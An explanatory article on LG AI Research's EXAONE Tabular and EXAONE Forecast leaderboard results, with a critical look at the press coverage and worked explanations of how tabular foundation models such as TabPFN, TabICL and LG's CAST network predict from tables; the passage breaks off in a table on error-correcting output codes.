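# LG's EXAONE Tabular and EXAONE Forecast and their first places on TabArena and GIFT-Eval

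## What did LG announce in August 2026?

On 7 August 2026, LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG, announced that its prediction models EXAONE Tabular and EXAONE Forecast had each taken first place in a category of a public leaderboard. These leaderboards rank models by their results on a shared set of test problems. EXAONE Tabular fills in a missing column of a table, such as whether each battery cell is defective. It led the classification category of TabArena, a leaderboard for predictions from tables. EXAONE Forecast predicts future values in a series of measurements, such as the monthly demand for a product. It led the zero-shot category of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting leaderboard from the American software company Salesforce.

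### Tables, series and the usual methods

Suppose a battery factory measured five cells and then learned which failed inspection. A sixth cell, F, has just come off the line. The figures are invented.

| Cell | Temperature (°C) | Voltage (V) | Defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3.71 | no |
| B | 26 | 3.69 | no |
| C | 41 | 3.70 | yes |
| D | 25 | 3.52 | yes |
| E | 36 | 3.68 | no |
| F | 27 | 3.66 | ? |

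In tabular data like this, each row is a case and each column is a property of it. The last column holds the labels, which are the answers a model must learn to predict. Predicting a category, as here, is called classification. It is binary when there are two possible answers and multiclass when there are more, such as "sound", "leaking" and "short-circuited". Predicting a number, such as each cell's capacity in ampere-hours, is called regression.

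For years, gradient-boosted trees have been the usual tool for both tasks. A program trains many small decision trees in sequence on one dataset, each correcting the errors of those before it. With "no" counted as 0 and "yes" as 1, the first tree might split the cells only by whether their voltage is below 3.60. Only D's is, and D failed, so the tree predicts 1 for such cells. It predicts 0.25 for all others, since one of the other four failed. That one was C, so its prediction is too low by 0.75. The program then trains a second tree on the errors of the first. This tree adds 0.75 if the temperature is above 40 and subtracts about 0.19 if it is not. Cell F gets 0.25 from the first tree and loses 0.19 to the second, which leaves a 6 percent chance of a defect. Real programs apply only part of each correction and train hundreds of trees.

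In *Rediscovering the Value of Field Data*, a post on LG AI Research's own site, Eo (2026) describes three such programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, as the long-standing standard for tables. Eo objects that they need a new training run for every dataset, with its own labelled rows and computing time. The two trees above can't be used to predict who will repay a loan, or even to make predictions about a cell of a different design.

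A foundation model is meant to remove that step. Its developers train it once on broad data, and users then apply it to many tasks. A user gives EXAONE Tabular the five labelled cells and the measurements of F, and it returns a prediction for F without further training.

Neural networks, the technology behind such models, were slow to work well on tables. In January 2024, Lee (2024) wrote for LG AI Research in *Tabular Learning Research Trends Observed at NeurIPS 2023* that deep learning had still "yet to show good performance" on tables, in contrast to images, text and audio. Two years later, in *Tabular Data War*, a seminar at Korea University, 이 (2026) called tables the "last bastion" of boosted trees and discussed how newer networks were catching up. LG's announcement is part of this competition between neural networks and boosted trees, although the rival LG singled out, Google's TabFM,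 is another foundation model.

A time series is a different kind of data that lists the values of one quantity in order of time. A shop's monthly sales of air conditioners over one year, in thousands, might be 31, 30, 38, 52, 88, 140, 165, 121, 60, 41, 33, 32. The task is to predict the next values. Unlike the order of the rows in the battery table, the order of these values matters, because shuffling them would remove the summer peak. The simplest forecast for the coming January repeats the last January's value, 31. A better one would also account for growth from year to year, if the series were long enough to show any.

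Forecasters have traditionally fitted a separate model to each series or group of series. In zero-shot forecasting, a model receives the twelve figures and predicts the thirteenth without having been trained on the dataset they come from.

Firms value such predictions because they can act on them before the outcome is known. A manufacturer that spots a doubtful cell at inspection can keep it out of a battery pack, and a retailer that foresees the July peak can order stock in spring. Eo lists clinical risk, credit scoring, equipment maintenance and quality control among the decisions that rely on tables. Firms usually have the data already, in sensor logs and customer records. Labels can be scarcer, because someone has to cut the cell open or wait to see whether the loan defaults, so a model that needs few labelled rows is more useful.

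### The announcement and its wording

*'산업 특화' LG 엑사원, 구글·알리바바 앞섰다* (이, 2026), a report for the news site ZDNet Korea, gave the fullest account in Korean. According to LG, EXAONE Tabular scored 1,760 points in TabArena's classification category, against 1,749 for TabFM, which Google had released the month before. The points are Elo ratings, which TabArena computes from pairwise wins and losses between models. The 11-point gap is small, since a 400-point gap corresponds to expected odds of 10 to 1. LG also claimed top-level performance on binary and multiclass problems taken separately.

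EXAONE Forecast came first in GIFT-Eval's zero-shot category and second in its agentic category. Reporters explained "agentic" differently. NewsTomato's *LG 엑사원, 구글·알리바바 제쳐…산업특화 AI '속도'* (2026) described systems that analyse data and make forecasts by themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *LG's 'EXAONE' Tops Global Industry-Specialized AI for Tabular and Time Series Data* described the category as measuring "the capability for work automation", which seems inconsistent with a leaderboard for forecasts.

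The most important qualification is that EXAONE Tabular's first place was for classification, which some accounts leave out. The Korean wording is awkward because it puts the model in "overall first place" (종합 1위) within one category, the "categorical data prediction category". "Overall" here seems to mean binary and multiclass problems together. "Categorical data" means that the value being predicted is a category, though it could also be read as tables whose columns hold categories.

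*LG '엑사원', 산업 데이터 예측 세계 1위⋯구글·알리바바 제쳐* (황, 2026), a report for the site iNews24, kept the category in the text, but the line under its headline has only "overall first in table data prediction". The headline of *LG 엑사원, 구글·알리바바 제쳤다…산업 예측 AI 잇단 세계 1위* (조, 2026) also omits the category, citing successive world first places in industrial prediction. The Asia Business Daily translated the full phrase for the category into English. The Investor, also in English, left it out, writing that EXAONE Tabular "posted an ELO rating of 1,760, ahead of Google's TabFM at 1,749" in an article that opens with LG's models topping global benchmarks.

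| Report | Classification category | GIFT-Eval by name | Second place in agentic category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 이, ZDNet Korea | yes | yes | yes |
| 황, iNews24 | in the text only | yes | no |
| NewsTomato | yes | no | yes |
| The Asia Business Daily | yes | yes | yes |
| The Investor | no | no | no |

LG AI Research's *EXAONE Tabular*, its description of the model for people who download it, ranks the model second on TabArena, behind TabFM, when classification and regression tasks are both counted. The Investor's report would lead a reader to conclude that it ranked first overall. The five reports give the same two ratings and quote the same executive, so they are best read as versions of one company statement rather than independent confirmations.

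Some press coverage also described "zero-shot" imprecisely. The term requires the particular dataset to be new to the model, which is a weaker condition than requiring a new field, though still a demanding one. The Investor explained it as predicting data from "an unfamiliar field" without additional training, and The Asia Business Daily wrote of domains the AI encounters for the first time. But according to ZDNet Korea, LG trained EXAONE Forecast on real data from internet use, sales, energy, the economy, healthcare and transport, along with a very large body of artificial series, so those fields are not new to the model.

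All five reports quote Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research. In The Investor's translation, Lim said the results show that data from manufacturing and other industries can be "a differentiated competitive advantage for Korea in AI". EXAONE Tabular's result does not show this because, as Eo explains, LG trained that model entirely on artificial tables, "without using a single row of real tabular data". Its TabArena rating therefore reflects LG's method of generating tables and the design of the network. Factory records may well be valuable when a firm applies the model to its own problems, but the leaderboard did not test that. Lim's argument is stronger for EXAONE Forecast, which LG trained partly on real data, though LG's statement did not make clear how much of that data came from the group's own companies.

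### The EXAONE family and language models

LG founded LG AI Research in December 2020 as the group's centre for AI. Its family of models is called EXAONE, which stands for "Expert AI for Everyone" (LG, 2024). The first, EXAONE 1.0, was a multimodal model, meaning it handled more than one kind of data, and it appeared in 2021 according to the timeline in LG AI Research's *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!*. Since then, most of the attention has gone to the general-purpose models, which generate text and can be used as chatbots. On 31 July 2026, a week before the announcement of EXAONE Tabular and EXAONE Forecast, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. A further trained version, K-EXAONE 2.5, followed in November. 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, reported its scores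 on office automation, web browsing and software development.

EXAONE Tabular has little in common with these models besides its name, and it cannot hold a conversation. Its classification version has about 20.8 million parameters, roughly 1/36,000 as many as K-EXAONE 2.0, and a separate version of similar size does regression. The software accepts only arrays of numbers, so users must first replace any words in a table, such as supplier names, with numeric codes. The classification version returns a probability for each category, and the regression version returns a number. LG's description excludes raw text, images, audio and video from the model's intended uses.

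The shared EXAONE name still causes confusion. The Asia Business Daily illustrated its report on the two prediction models with a photograph from the 2023 launch of EXAONE 2.0, a large multimodal model. In September 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* (Nam, 2026), an article in The Korea Times, described a group of products, including EXAONE Tabular, as "based on its EXAONE large language model". That is wrong for EXAONE Tabular, which LG trained from scratch on tables alone.

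A language model can also read a table, but only as text. Cell A becomes something like "temperature 24, voltage 3.71, not defective", which the model splits into tokens, the short pieces of text it works with. A number such as 3.71 may become several tokens, and the model has to work out from them that 3.71 is slightly more than 3.69. Writing the table as text also forces an order on the rows, although the order of cells in the battery table means nothing. The text can also get very long. Ten thousand cells with fifty measurements each make half a million numbers, which would take up well over a million tokens.

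A model built for tables receives each value as a number, along with its row and column. This is what the press meant by saying that EXAONE Tabular "directly understands" rows and columns. But it has no general knowledge to draw on. A language model trained on text about overheating damaging batteries could flag cell C as possibly defective without any labels. EXAONE Tabular has to infer from the labelled rows whether high values like cell C's go with defects.

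Lim made a similar argument at an LG event in September, saying that general-purpose AI often fails to properly process the large, complex data of industrial sites (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원 "삼성도 원하면 '엑사원 태뷸러' 제공⋯누구와도 협력*). Lim was speaking as a seller, and the claim covers only part of what language models can do with a table. A language model that can write and run programs can write a short script that trains gradient-boosted trees on half a million numbers, or one that calls a model like EXAONE Tabular, without reading the numbers itself. The language model then chooses and runs the tool, but a method made for tables still makes the prediction.

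## How can one pretrained model predict from a table it has never seen?

EXAONE Tabular belongs to a family of models that began in 2022 with TabPFN, a small neural network from the University of Freiburg in Germany. These models predict by in-context learning, which means they take labelled examples as part of their input and use them to predict new cases without changing their parameters. Language models do something similar when a prompt includes a few solved examples before the question.

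### From labelled rows to a probability

In the battery table, the labelled cells A to E are the support set, and cell F, whose label is missing, is the query set. Both enter the network together. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) turns each row into one token, here a list of numbers that the network can process, and adds the labels to the tokens of the support rows. The tokens then pass through a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

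A transformer compares tokens through attention. For cell F, an attention layer scores each support row by its similarity to F, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and updates F's token with information from the support rows in those proportions. The network learns what counts as similar during training. Support rows also exchange information with one another, layer after layer. Query rows draw only on support rows, so the prediction for F does not depend on which other unlabelled cells are in the batch.

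After the last layer, the network converts F's token into a probability for each label. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, which now develops TabPFN, describes a version of this step that is easy to follow by hand. The network compares F with the support rows one last time, gives each row a weight, and takes the weighted average of their labels. In an invented example, the weights are 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.02 for C, 0.13 for D and 0.15 for E. Only C and D are defective, so F's chance of a defect is 0.02 + 0.13, or 15 percent. The real model averages several such estimates.

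Boosted trees need a new training run for every dataset, and users usually also search for good settings, such as the number and depth of the trees. Once trained, the trees can predict without the labelled rows. An in-context model needs no training run for a new dataset, but it needs the labelled rows every time it predicts.

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that the second version of TabPFN outperformed boosted trees tuned for four hours on classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, taking 2.8 seconds on average. But with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict a single new row, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost. TabPFN can avoid much repeated work by storing its intermediate results for the support rows, but a factory that checks thousands of cells a second might still prefer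 trees.

### Training on artificial tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the training method behind this ability. They named the resulting models prior-data fitted networks, which later papers also call prior-fitted networks. Training repeats four steps:

1. A program generates an artificial dataset at random.
2. It hides the labels of some rows.
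3. The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden labels.
4. The training program computes the loss, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The next round uses a new dataset with different columns and a different rule linking them to the label, so memorising old answers does not help. The network can improve only by getting better at working out the rule from the support rows. The first TabPFN trained on about 9.2 million datasets in 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and the second trained on around 100 million. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, an overview from December 2025, describes this as moving the work of learning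 from each new dataset to a single training phase.

The method has a basis in Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible explanations of the data before anyone has seen them. Here the dataset generator defines the prior. Each explanation, written φ, is one mechanism that could have produced the table. If D is the support set, x the measurements of a query row and y its label, the ideal prediction is the posterior predictive distribution:

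p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ, where p(φ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) p(φ)

Each mechanism φ gives its own prediction, p(y | x, φ). The prediction's weight depends on how common the mechanism is under the prior, p(φ), and how well it explains the support set, p(D | φ). Suppose the generator had only two mechanisms, equally common: heat causes defects in one, and low voltage causes them in the other. If the observed labels of cells A to E have probability 0.02 under the heat mechanism and 0.06 under the voltage mechanism, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If the heat mechanism gives F a 4 percent chance of a defect and the voltage mechanism gives it 20 percent, the combined prediction is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 20, or 16 percent.

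A real generator has too many mechanisms to add up in this way, but training gets close to the same answer without doing so. If the hidden label is "yes" in 16 percent of the artificial tables whose visible entries match the battery table exactly, a network minimizes its average loss on those tables by outputting 16 percent, which is also the posterior predictive probability. Müller and colleagues proved the general result in two lines. The expected loss equals the average cross-entropy between the posterior predictive distribution and the network's output, and cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are the same.

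The network's predictions were also almost indistinguishable from the exact answer for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models for which that answer can be computed. When the settings of the Gaussian process were unknown, the exact answer could not be computed, but the network came closer to it than two standard approximations did and ran at least 200 times faster.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal prediction and that training finds it. It also applies only to tables from the chosen generator, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions for a real battery factory. The generator therefore has to cover mechanisms that resemble those behind real tables.

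### Generating a table from causes and noise

TabPFN's generator relies on structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables in which each is computed from its direct causes plus noise: zᵢ = fᵢ(causes of zᵢ, εᵢ), where fᵢ is some function and εᵢ is the noise. A small one has three variables. The first, z₁, is drawn at random, and the others follow from two equations:

z₂ = 2z₁ + ε₂

z₃ = max(0, z₂) + ε₃

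Four random draws of z₁ and the noise give four rows.

| Row | z₁ | ε₂ | z₂ | ε₃ | z₃ | Label from z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |

In row 1, z₂ is 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, and z₃ is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The generator then picks a column as the target, here z₂. For a regression task, it would keep the numbers. For classification, TabPFN's generator picks cut-off points at random from the target's values. With a single cut-off at 0.3, values above it become class 1 and the rest class 0.

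The network receives z₁, z₃ and the label for rows 1 to 3, and only z₁ and z₃ for row 4. It never receives the equations, the noise or the numerical values of z₂. If it gives class 1 a probability of 30 percent for row 4, the correct class gets 70 percent, and the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36.

In this table z₁ is a cause of the target and z₃ is an effect of it. Real tables also mix causes and effects. A high temperature, for example, may damage a battery cell or be a symptom of damage. The network can predict the target without distinguishing between the two. Hollmann and colleagues state that TabPFN does not perform causal inference, so if it predicts that hot cells are likely to fail, the factory cannot conclude that cooling them would help.

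Actual generators draw a new graph of causes and new functions for every dataset. The first TabPFN's generator favoured graphs with few variables, on the principle that simple explanations are more likely, and took half its datasets from random neural networks instead. Later generators added decision trees and a wider range of functions. Hollmann and colleagues point out that artificial data also avoids privacy and copyright problems and keeps test datasets from leaking into training. However, a rival model, TabDPT, was trained on real tables with competitive results.

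### From whole rows to cells and back

The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows, 100 numerical columns and 10 classes. On 18 small datasets within those limits, it clearly beat boosted trees. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Should Be a Research Priority* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2024) noted that XGBoost was still among the best methods in general comparisons at the time. But it took TabPFN's ability to predict on real data after training on artificial data as a hint that tables share more structure than some earlier work had suggested.

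TabPFN v2, published in *Nature* in January 2025, gives each cell its own token, or in its default version each pair of cells in a row. Its layers alternate between attention among the cells in a row, such as F's temperature and voltage, and attention among the cells in a column, such as all the temperatures. The new version also handles regression, categories and missing values, and works well on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

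Attention over cells takes a lot of computation. In a table with n rows and m columns, comparing all pairs of rows takes about n² comparisons in each of the m columns, and comparing all pairs of columns takes about m² in each of the n rows. The total grows as n²m + nm², which is the formula *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives for this design. The *Nature* paper gives n² + m², which captures the quadratic growth in each direction but leaves out the multiplication by the number of columns and rows.

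A year earlier, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *TabICL*, had reduced this cost by compressing each row before comparing rows. Their model works in three stages:

- The first stage goes through each column and encodes every value in light of the column's distribution, so that 41 °C registers as high among these cells. It does so through 128 summary vectors, which avoids comparing all pairs of rows.
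- The second stage compares the values within each row and condenses them into a single vector of 512 numbers.
- The third stage adds the labels and runs in-context learning on these vectors, one per row.

The number of comparisons falls to n² + nm², because the model no longer compares rows separately for each column. For 10,000 rows and 100 columns, attention over cells needs about 10.1 billion comparisons and compression reduces this to 200 million, a factor of 50. The measured difference was smaller, with TabPFN v2 taking 100 seconds and TabICL taking 20, because the formulas leave out the time each comparison takes and all the other work in the network. The reduction also depends on the table's shape. With 1,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the number only falls from 6 billion to 4 billion, because comparisons between columns make up most of both totals.

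Compression can give different rows nearly the same vector. If two columns have the same distribution, the first stage encodes their values alike, and the second may not preserve which value came from which column. Qu and colleagues showed this happening to many rows in a balance-scale dataset, where all four columns take the same five values equally often. They fixed it by marking each column's position, but this made the predictions depend on column order, which should not matter. TabICL therefore averages its predictions over several copies of the table with the columns shuffled.

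TabICLv2 followed in February 2026. It adds the labels before compressing the columns, so the compression can depend on which columns matter. It also sharpens attention as tables grow, because otherwise attention spreads over so many rows that the relevant ones get little weight. Unlike TabICL, it can do regression, which it does by predicting 999 quantiles, the values below which 0.1 percent, 0.2 percent and so on of outcomes should fall. Without any tuning, it did better on TabArena than a tuned ensemble of TabPFN-2.5 models. TabPFN-2.5 is a larger successor to TabPFN v2 that still uses attention over cells.

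In May 2026, Prior Labs built TabPFN-3 on TabICL's compression and returned to representing each row as one vector. The company reports that TabPFN-3 is up to 20 times faster than TabPFN-2.5.

| Model | Date | Units that the network compares | Largest tables, according to its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | July 2022 | rows | 1,000 rows × 100 columns |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | cells | 10,000 × 500 |
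| TabICL | February 2025 | cells, then compressed rows | 500,000 × 500 |
| TabICLv2 | February 2026 | cells, then compressed rows | 1,000,000 × 500 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | cells, then compressed rows | 1,000,000 × 200 or 100,000 × 2,000 |

These limits are only roughly comparable. The figures for the two TabICL models are sizes that the software can process, while those for TabPFN-3 are sizes at which Prior Labs found leading accuracy. Sources also differ on TabPFN-2.5. Prior Labs lists 100,000 rows, while the review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists 50,000.

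A fixed-length vector can hold only a limited amount of information, and Prior Labs acknowledges that early compression can become a bottleneck when a table has very many rows and columns. The design has spread despite this limit. *TAFFY* (2026), a model from October, keeps TabICLv2's column and row stages and runs the final stage in a loop. Prior Labs has made a newer model, TabPFN-3.5, the default in its software.

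### What the trained networks compute

Models with quite different designs reach similar accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them on 49 classification datasets to find out whether they also work the same way.

In TabPFN v2, one late layer does roughly what the 15 percent example did for cell F. It attends mostly to a few support rows, and a weighted vote over their labels gives 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with 85.4 percent for the full model. Forcing that layer to weight all support rows equally cut accuracy to 49 percent, no better than always guessing the most common label.

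TabICLv2 instead pools the support rows of each class. Giving a query row the label of the class whose support rows have the nearest average final vector yields 85.4 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for the full model. The battery table illustrates this rule with raw measurements, though the model uses its own vectors. The sound cells average 28.7 °C and 3.69 V, and the defective ones average 33.0 °C and 3.61 V. Cell F, at 27 °C and 3.66 V, is closer to the sound average on both measurements, so the rule labels it sound.

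Each model does much worse with the other's rule. TabPFN v2 lost 33 percentage points of accuracy with class averages, and TabICLv2 lost 40 with the weighted vote. Both models share a weakness because their predictions depend directly on the support rows. Flipping the labels of the rows closest to all the others reduced each model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

Biloš and colleagues also found that much of TabICLv2's network contributes little. Its final stage has 12 blocks and holds about 95 percent of the parameters, but after the first block, a simple nearest-neighbour rule predicted the labels with 82.4 percent accuracy, four points below the full model.

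Averages like these can hide the rows for which the later layers matter. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied all 24 layers of TabPFN-3's final stage. Across 72 datasets, accuracy rose from 82.2 percent at an early layer to 85.6 percent at the last. It rose more for ambiguous rows, which resemble more than one class, than for clear-cut ones. Replacing the layers with copies of a single one, or changing their order, made predictions worse on average. A model could perhaps skip the later layers for clear-cut rows, but removing those layers altogether would make predictions worse for ambiguous rows.

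### Better data or a better network?

In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the mechanistic study as a reason to leave the final stage unchanged and improve two earlier parts, the artificial data and the stages that encode each row. This goes further than the study itself, in which Biloš and colleagues did not vary the training data and listed its influence as an open question.

TabAbax, a model from the Chinese company Bairong, provides a more direct test. Its developers started from TabICLv2 and made several changes to the data generator, including using a wider range of functions, making some classes much rarer than others, as in real data, and no longer distorting the numerical targets after generating them. They first trained TabICLv2's unmodified network on the new data. They then trained a version with a second round of column and row attention before compression and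 a richer encoding of each number. The table gives the Elo ratings on TabArena.

| Version | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 1,688 | 1,571 |
| Same network, new artificial data | 1,916 (+228) | 1,583 (+12) |
| New data and new encoder | 2,024 (+108 more) | 1,647 (+64 more) |

For regression, better data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. A lead of 228 points means expected odds of about 3.7 to 1. For classification, the data added 12 points, or odds of 1.07 to 1, which is hard to tell from no effect. Another TabArena measure, the average gap to the best method on each dataset, got slightly worse.

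Cheng and colleagues suggest that regression improved more than classification because undistorted targets are smoother, and smoothness matters less when the target is a category. This is plausible, but they changed several parts of the generator at once and did not test them separately. The regression result is also based on only 13 datasets.

No version combined the new encoder with the old data, so the shares of the improvement credited to data and network might be different if the changes had been made in the other order. Similar earlier experiments on TabICLv2 give a reason to expect this. Qu and colleagues found that the choice of generator had the largest effect of any component, but only with the right network. TabICLv2's network did worse than the original TabICL when trained on TabICL's data, and TabICL's network gained nothing from the new data. A first place in classification,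 like EXAONE Tabular's, therefore can't be credited to artificial data alone, and the TabAbax figures suggest that network design may matter more for classification.

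## How does EXAONE Tabular work?

EXAONE Tabular uses the Cross-axis Summary Transformer (CAST), a network LG designed in-house. Like TabPFN v2, CAST keeps a token for every value in the table. Its 12 layers refine those tokens in sequence and, unlike TabICL's second stage, never compress a row into a single vector.

### Inside one layer

The battery table has 12 entries, two measurements for each of six battery cells. CAST represents each entry as a token of 192 numbers. Each row also has a token for its label, which is still unknown for cell F.

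As in TabPFN v2, attention runs across both columns and rows. Across columns, the token for C's temperature, 41 °C, gets information about C's voltage, 3.70 V, and its label, defective. Across rows, the token for F's temperature, 27 °C, gets information from the temperature tokens of A to E, mostly from those it resembles. The closest match is B's, at 26 °C, which already contains some information about B's voltage and label. F's token therefore gets the information that a cell at nearly the same temperature had a voltage of 3.69 V and passed inspection.

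The network needs attention across both columns and rows when the effect of one column depends on another. If heat ruins a cell only when its voltage is also low, neither column alone separates good cells from bad ones. Attention across columns puts the combination into each token, and attention across rows can then compare combinations. In LG AI Research's published configuration, each layer runs attention across columns twice, for a total of 24 times in the network.

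Eo describes the attention across rows as conditioned on the support set. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the attention in TabPFN v2 the same way. Like TabICLv2, CAST sharpens attention as tables grow. Suppose one support row is relevant to F and scores 4 points higher than all the others. Standard attention raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the relevant row gets 36 percent of the weight among 100 support rows but only 0.5 percent among 10,000. CAST uses a correction called SSMax (scalable softmax), which multiplies the scores by a learned factor and by the logarithm of the number of tokens. If that leaves the scores unchanged at 100 rows, it doubles them at 10,000, and the relevant row gets 23 percent.

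| Setting | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | rounds of attention in both directions |
| Width | 192 | numbers in each token |
| Attention heads | 6 | attention calculations that run side by side |
| Feed-forward expansion | 4 | after attention, each token expands to 768 numbers and shrinks back to 192 |
| Feature-level summary tokens | 3 | extra tokens, explained below |
| Row-level summary tokens | 32 | extra tokens, explained below |
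| Parameters, classification | 20,807,866 | |
| Parameters, regression | 21,110,247 | |

### The summary tokens

The "summary" in CAST's name refers to extra tokens that don't represent any particular value in the table. *InducedTFMs* (Gobbi, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) explains the general principle for its own network. A few learned vectors first gather information from all the tokens in a column, each forming a different weighted average. Every token then takes information from these averages. If each of 10,000 values in a column attended to every other, the column would need 100 million comparisons. With 32 summary tokens, it needs 32 × 10,000 in each direction, or 640,000 in total.

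CAST uses item summaries to describe rows and feature summaries to describe columns. In the configuration, the labels "feature-level" and "row-level" could each refer to either kind of summary. Each row probably has three summary tokens and each column has 32, because a column usually has far more entries to summarise than a row.

According to Eo, row and column summaries exchange information only through the tokens of individual entries. For example, a summary of the temperature column might record that three cells are between 24 and 26 °C and two are much hotter. That information can reach the summary of cell C only through C's temperature token.

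Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, and Gobbi and colleagues both group CAST with TabPFN v2, in which entries attend to one another directly and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rows. If they are right, the summary tokens give information a second route through the network but do not greatly reduce the computation it needs. Eo also writes that the summaries mediate attention in both directions, which could suggest instead that entries never attend to one another directly, as in Gobbi and colleagues' network.

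They also make CAST look less unusual than in Eo's account, which contrasts it with models that compress rows. TabPFN v2, TabPFN-2.5 and several others already kept every entry. Grabocka traces the alternation between rows and columns to a 2022 method for inferring causes from data. Some models that compress rows have since adopted this alternation. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), TabFM and TabPFN-3.5 alternate between columns and rows layer by layer but still compress the rows before the final stage.

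An experiment by Gobbi and colleagues suggests that keeping every entry can help. They trained two networks on the same artificial tables for the same number of steps, one that kept every entry, like TabPFN v2, and one that compressed rows, like TabICLv2. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, the network that kept every entry reached an Elo rating of 1,419, against 1,280 for the other, and won 75 percent of their direct comparisons. However, the training was short and used tables of at most 1,024 rows. When each design gets its own full training, TabICLv2 outperforms TabPFN v2. The experiment also doesn't show how much CAST's summary tokens contribute, because Gobbi and colleagues did not train CAST.

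Keeping every entry takes more memory than compressing each row. TabICL's compressed row holds 512 numbers regardless of how many columns the table has, while CAST needs 19,200 numbers for a row with 100 columns. For 10,000 rows, that makes 192 million numbers, or 384 megabytes at the two bytes per number that LG's software uses by default. The classification model is a small download, with about 42 megabytes of parameters, but a large table can still fill a graphics processor's memory.

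### Artificial tables with gaps

LG trained both versions on tables from its own generator. As in TabPFN, the generator draws a random structural causal model for each table. Eo describes the models' graphs as directed and acyclic, so arrows run from cause to effect and no variable can cause itself through a loop. Some of the mechanisms that compute a variable from its causes are non-linear formulas, and others are rules like those in a decision tree, such as "if the first cause is above 0.5 and the second is below 2, the value is 3, and otherwise it is 1".

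The result is cleaner than most real records, so the generator roughens it. It cuts some numerical columns into categories, distorts others and deletes values. Applied to the earlier four-row table of z₁ and z₃, these steps might produce this version:

| Row | z₁ as a code | z₃ cubed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | missing | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00 | ? |

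The codes 0, 1 and 2 stand for low, middle and high values of z₁. Row 4 now has the same code as row 1, although the original values were −0.2 and 0.5. The network has to learn to predict labels despite this loss of detail, which is common in real tables that record a grade or a supplier number instead of a measurement.

Gaps in data can be informative. A thermometer may fail at random, but if it fails because a cell overheats, the missing reading is a warning. Eo reports that LG modelled the gaps on patterns found in real data.

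LG trained the model only on synthetic tables, but it drew on knowledge of real ones by designing the generator to recreate distributions that are likely to occur in practice. The generator is proprietary, so other researchers can't train a different network on LG's tables. Bairong's developers were able to do this with the data for TabAbax, on which they trained TabICLv2's network. Grabocka sees this as a wider problem in the field. Models differ in their training data, computing budgets, table preparation and ensembling all at once, so researchers can't tell from a good score which of these produced it.

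### Predicting a category

A programmer uses the classification model through two calls, *fit* and *predict*. Suppose the factory has 3,000 labelled cells with 240 measurements each and wants predictions for 500 new cells.

In most machine-learning software, *fit* trains a model. Here it only stores the labelled rows and prepares the columns. The network accepts at most 100 columns, so *fit* also has to discard 140 of the 240. According to LG AI Research, it does so in four steps:

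1. It passes a sample of up to 512 labelled rows through the network once.
2. For each column, it measures the attention from the label's token and from the item summaries. It multiplies each attention weight by the size of the vector that the column passes on, because a column can attract attention and still contribute almost nothing.
3. It rescales both measurements to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.
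4. It keeps the 100 columns with the highest averages.

Suppose temperature, voltage and humidity score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on attention from the label, and 0.6, 1.2 and 0.3 on attention from the summaries. After rescaling, temperature scores 1 and 0.33, voltage scores 0.5 and 1, and humidity scores 0 on both. Voltage ranks first with an average of 0.75, and temperature is second with 0.67.

The model then uses the same 100 columns for every prediction. If 1 percent of the factory's cells are defective, a random sample of 512 contains about five defective ones, so the selection might leave out a measurement that reveals only a rare fault. Users can't turn the selection off in the current version, but they can avoid it by choosing 100 columns themselves.

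When the programmer asks for predictions, the software runs the network on eight differently prepared versions of the table and averages the probabilities. If the eight runs give one new cell a 12, 18, 15, 10, 22, 14, 17 and 12 percent chance of a defect, the average is 15 percent. The *predict* call returns only the most likely class, which here is "not defective". A separate call returns the probabilities, which the factory would need if it wanted to recheck every cell with a defect risk above 10 percent.

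The network's output has room for ten classes. For tables with more, the software uses error-correcting output codes, which turn one large problem into several binary ones. Each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones. Four classes are enough to show the principle:

| Condition | Codeword |
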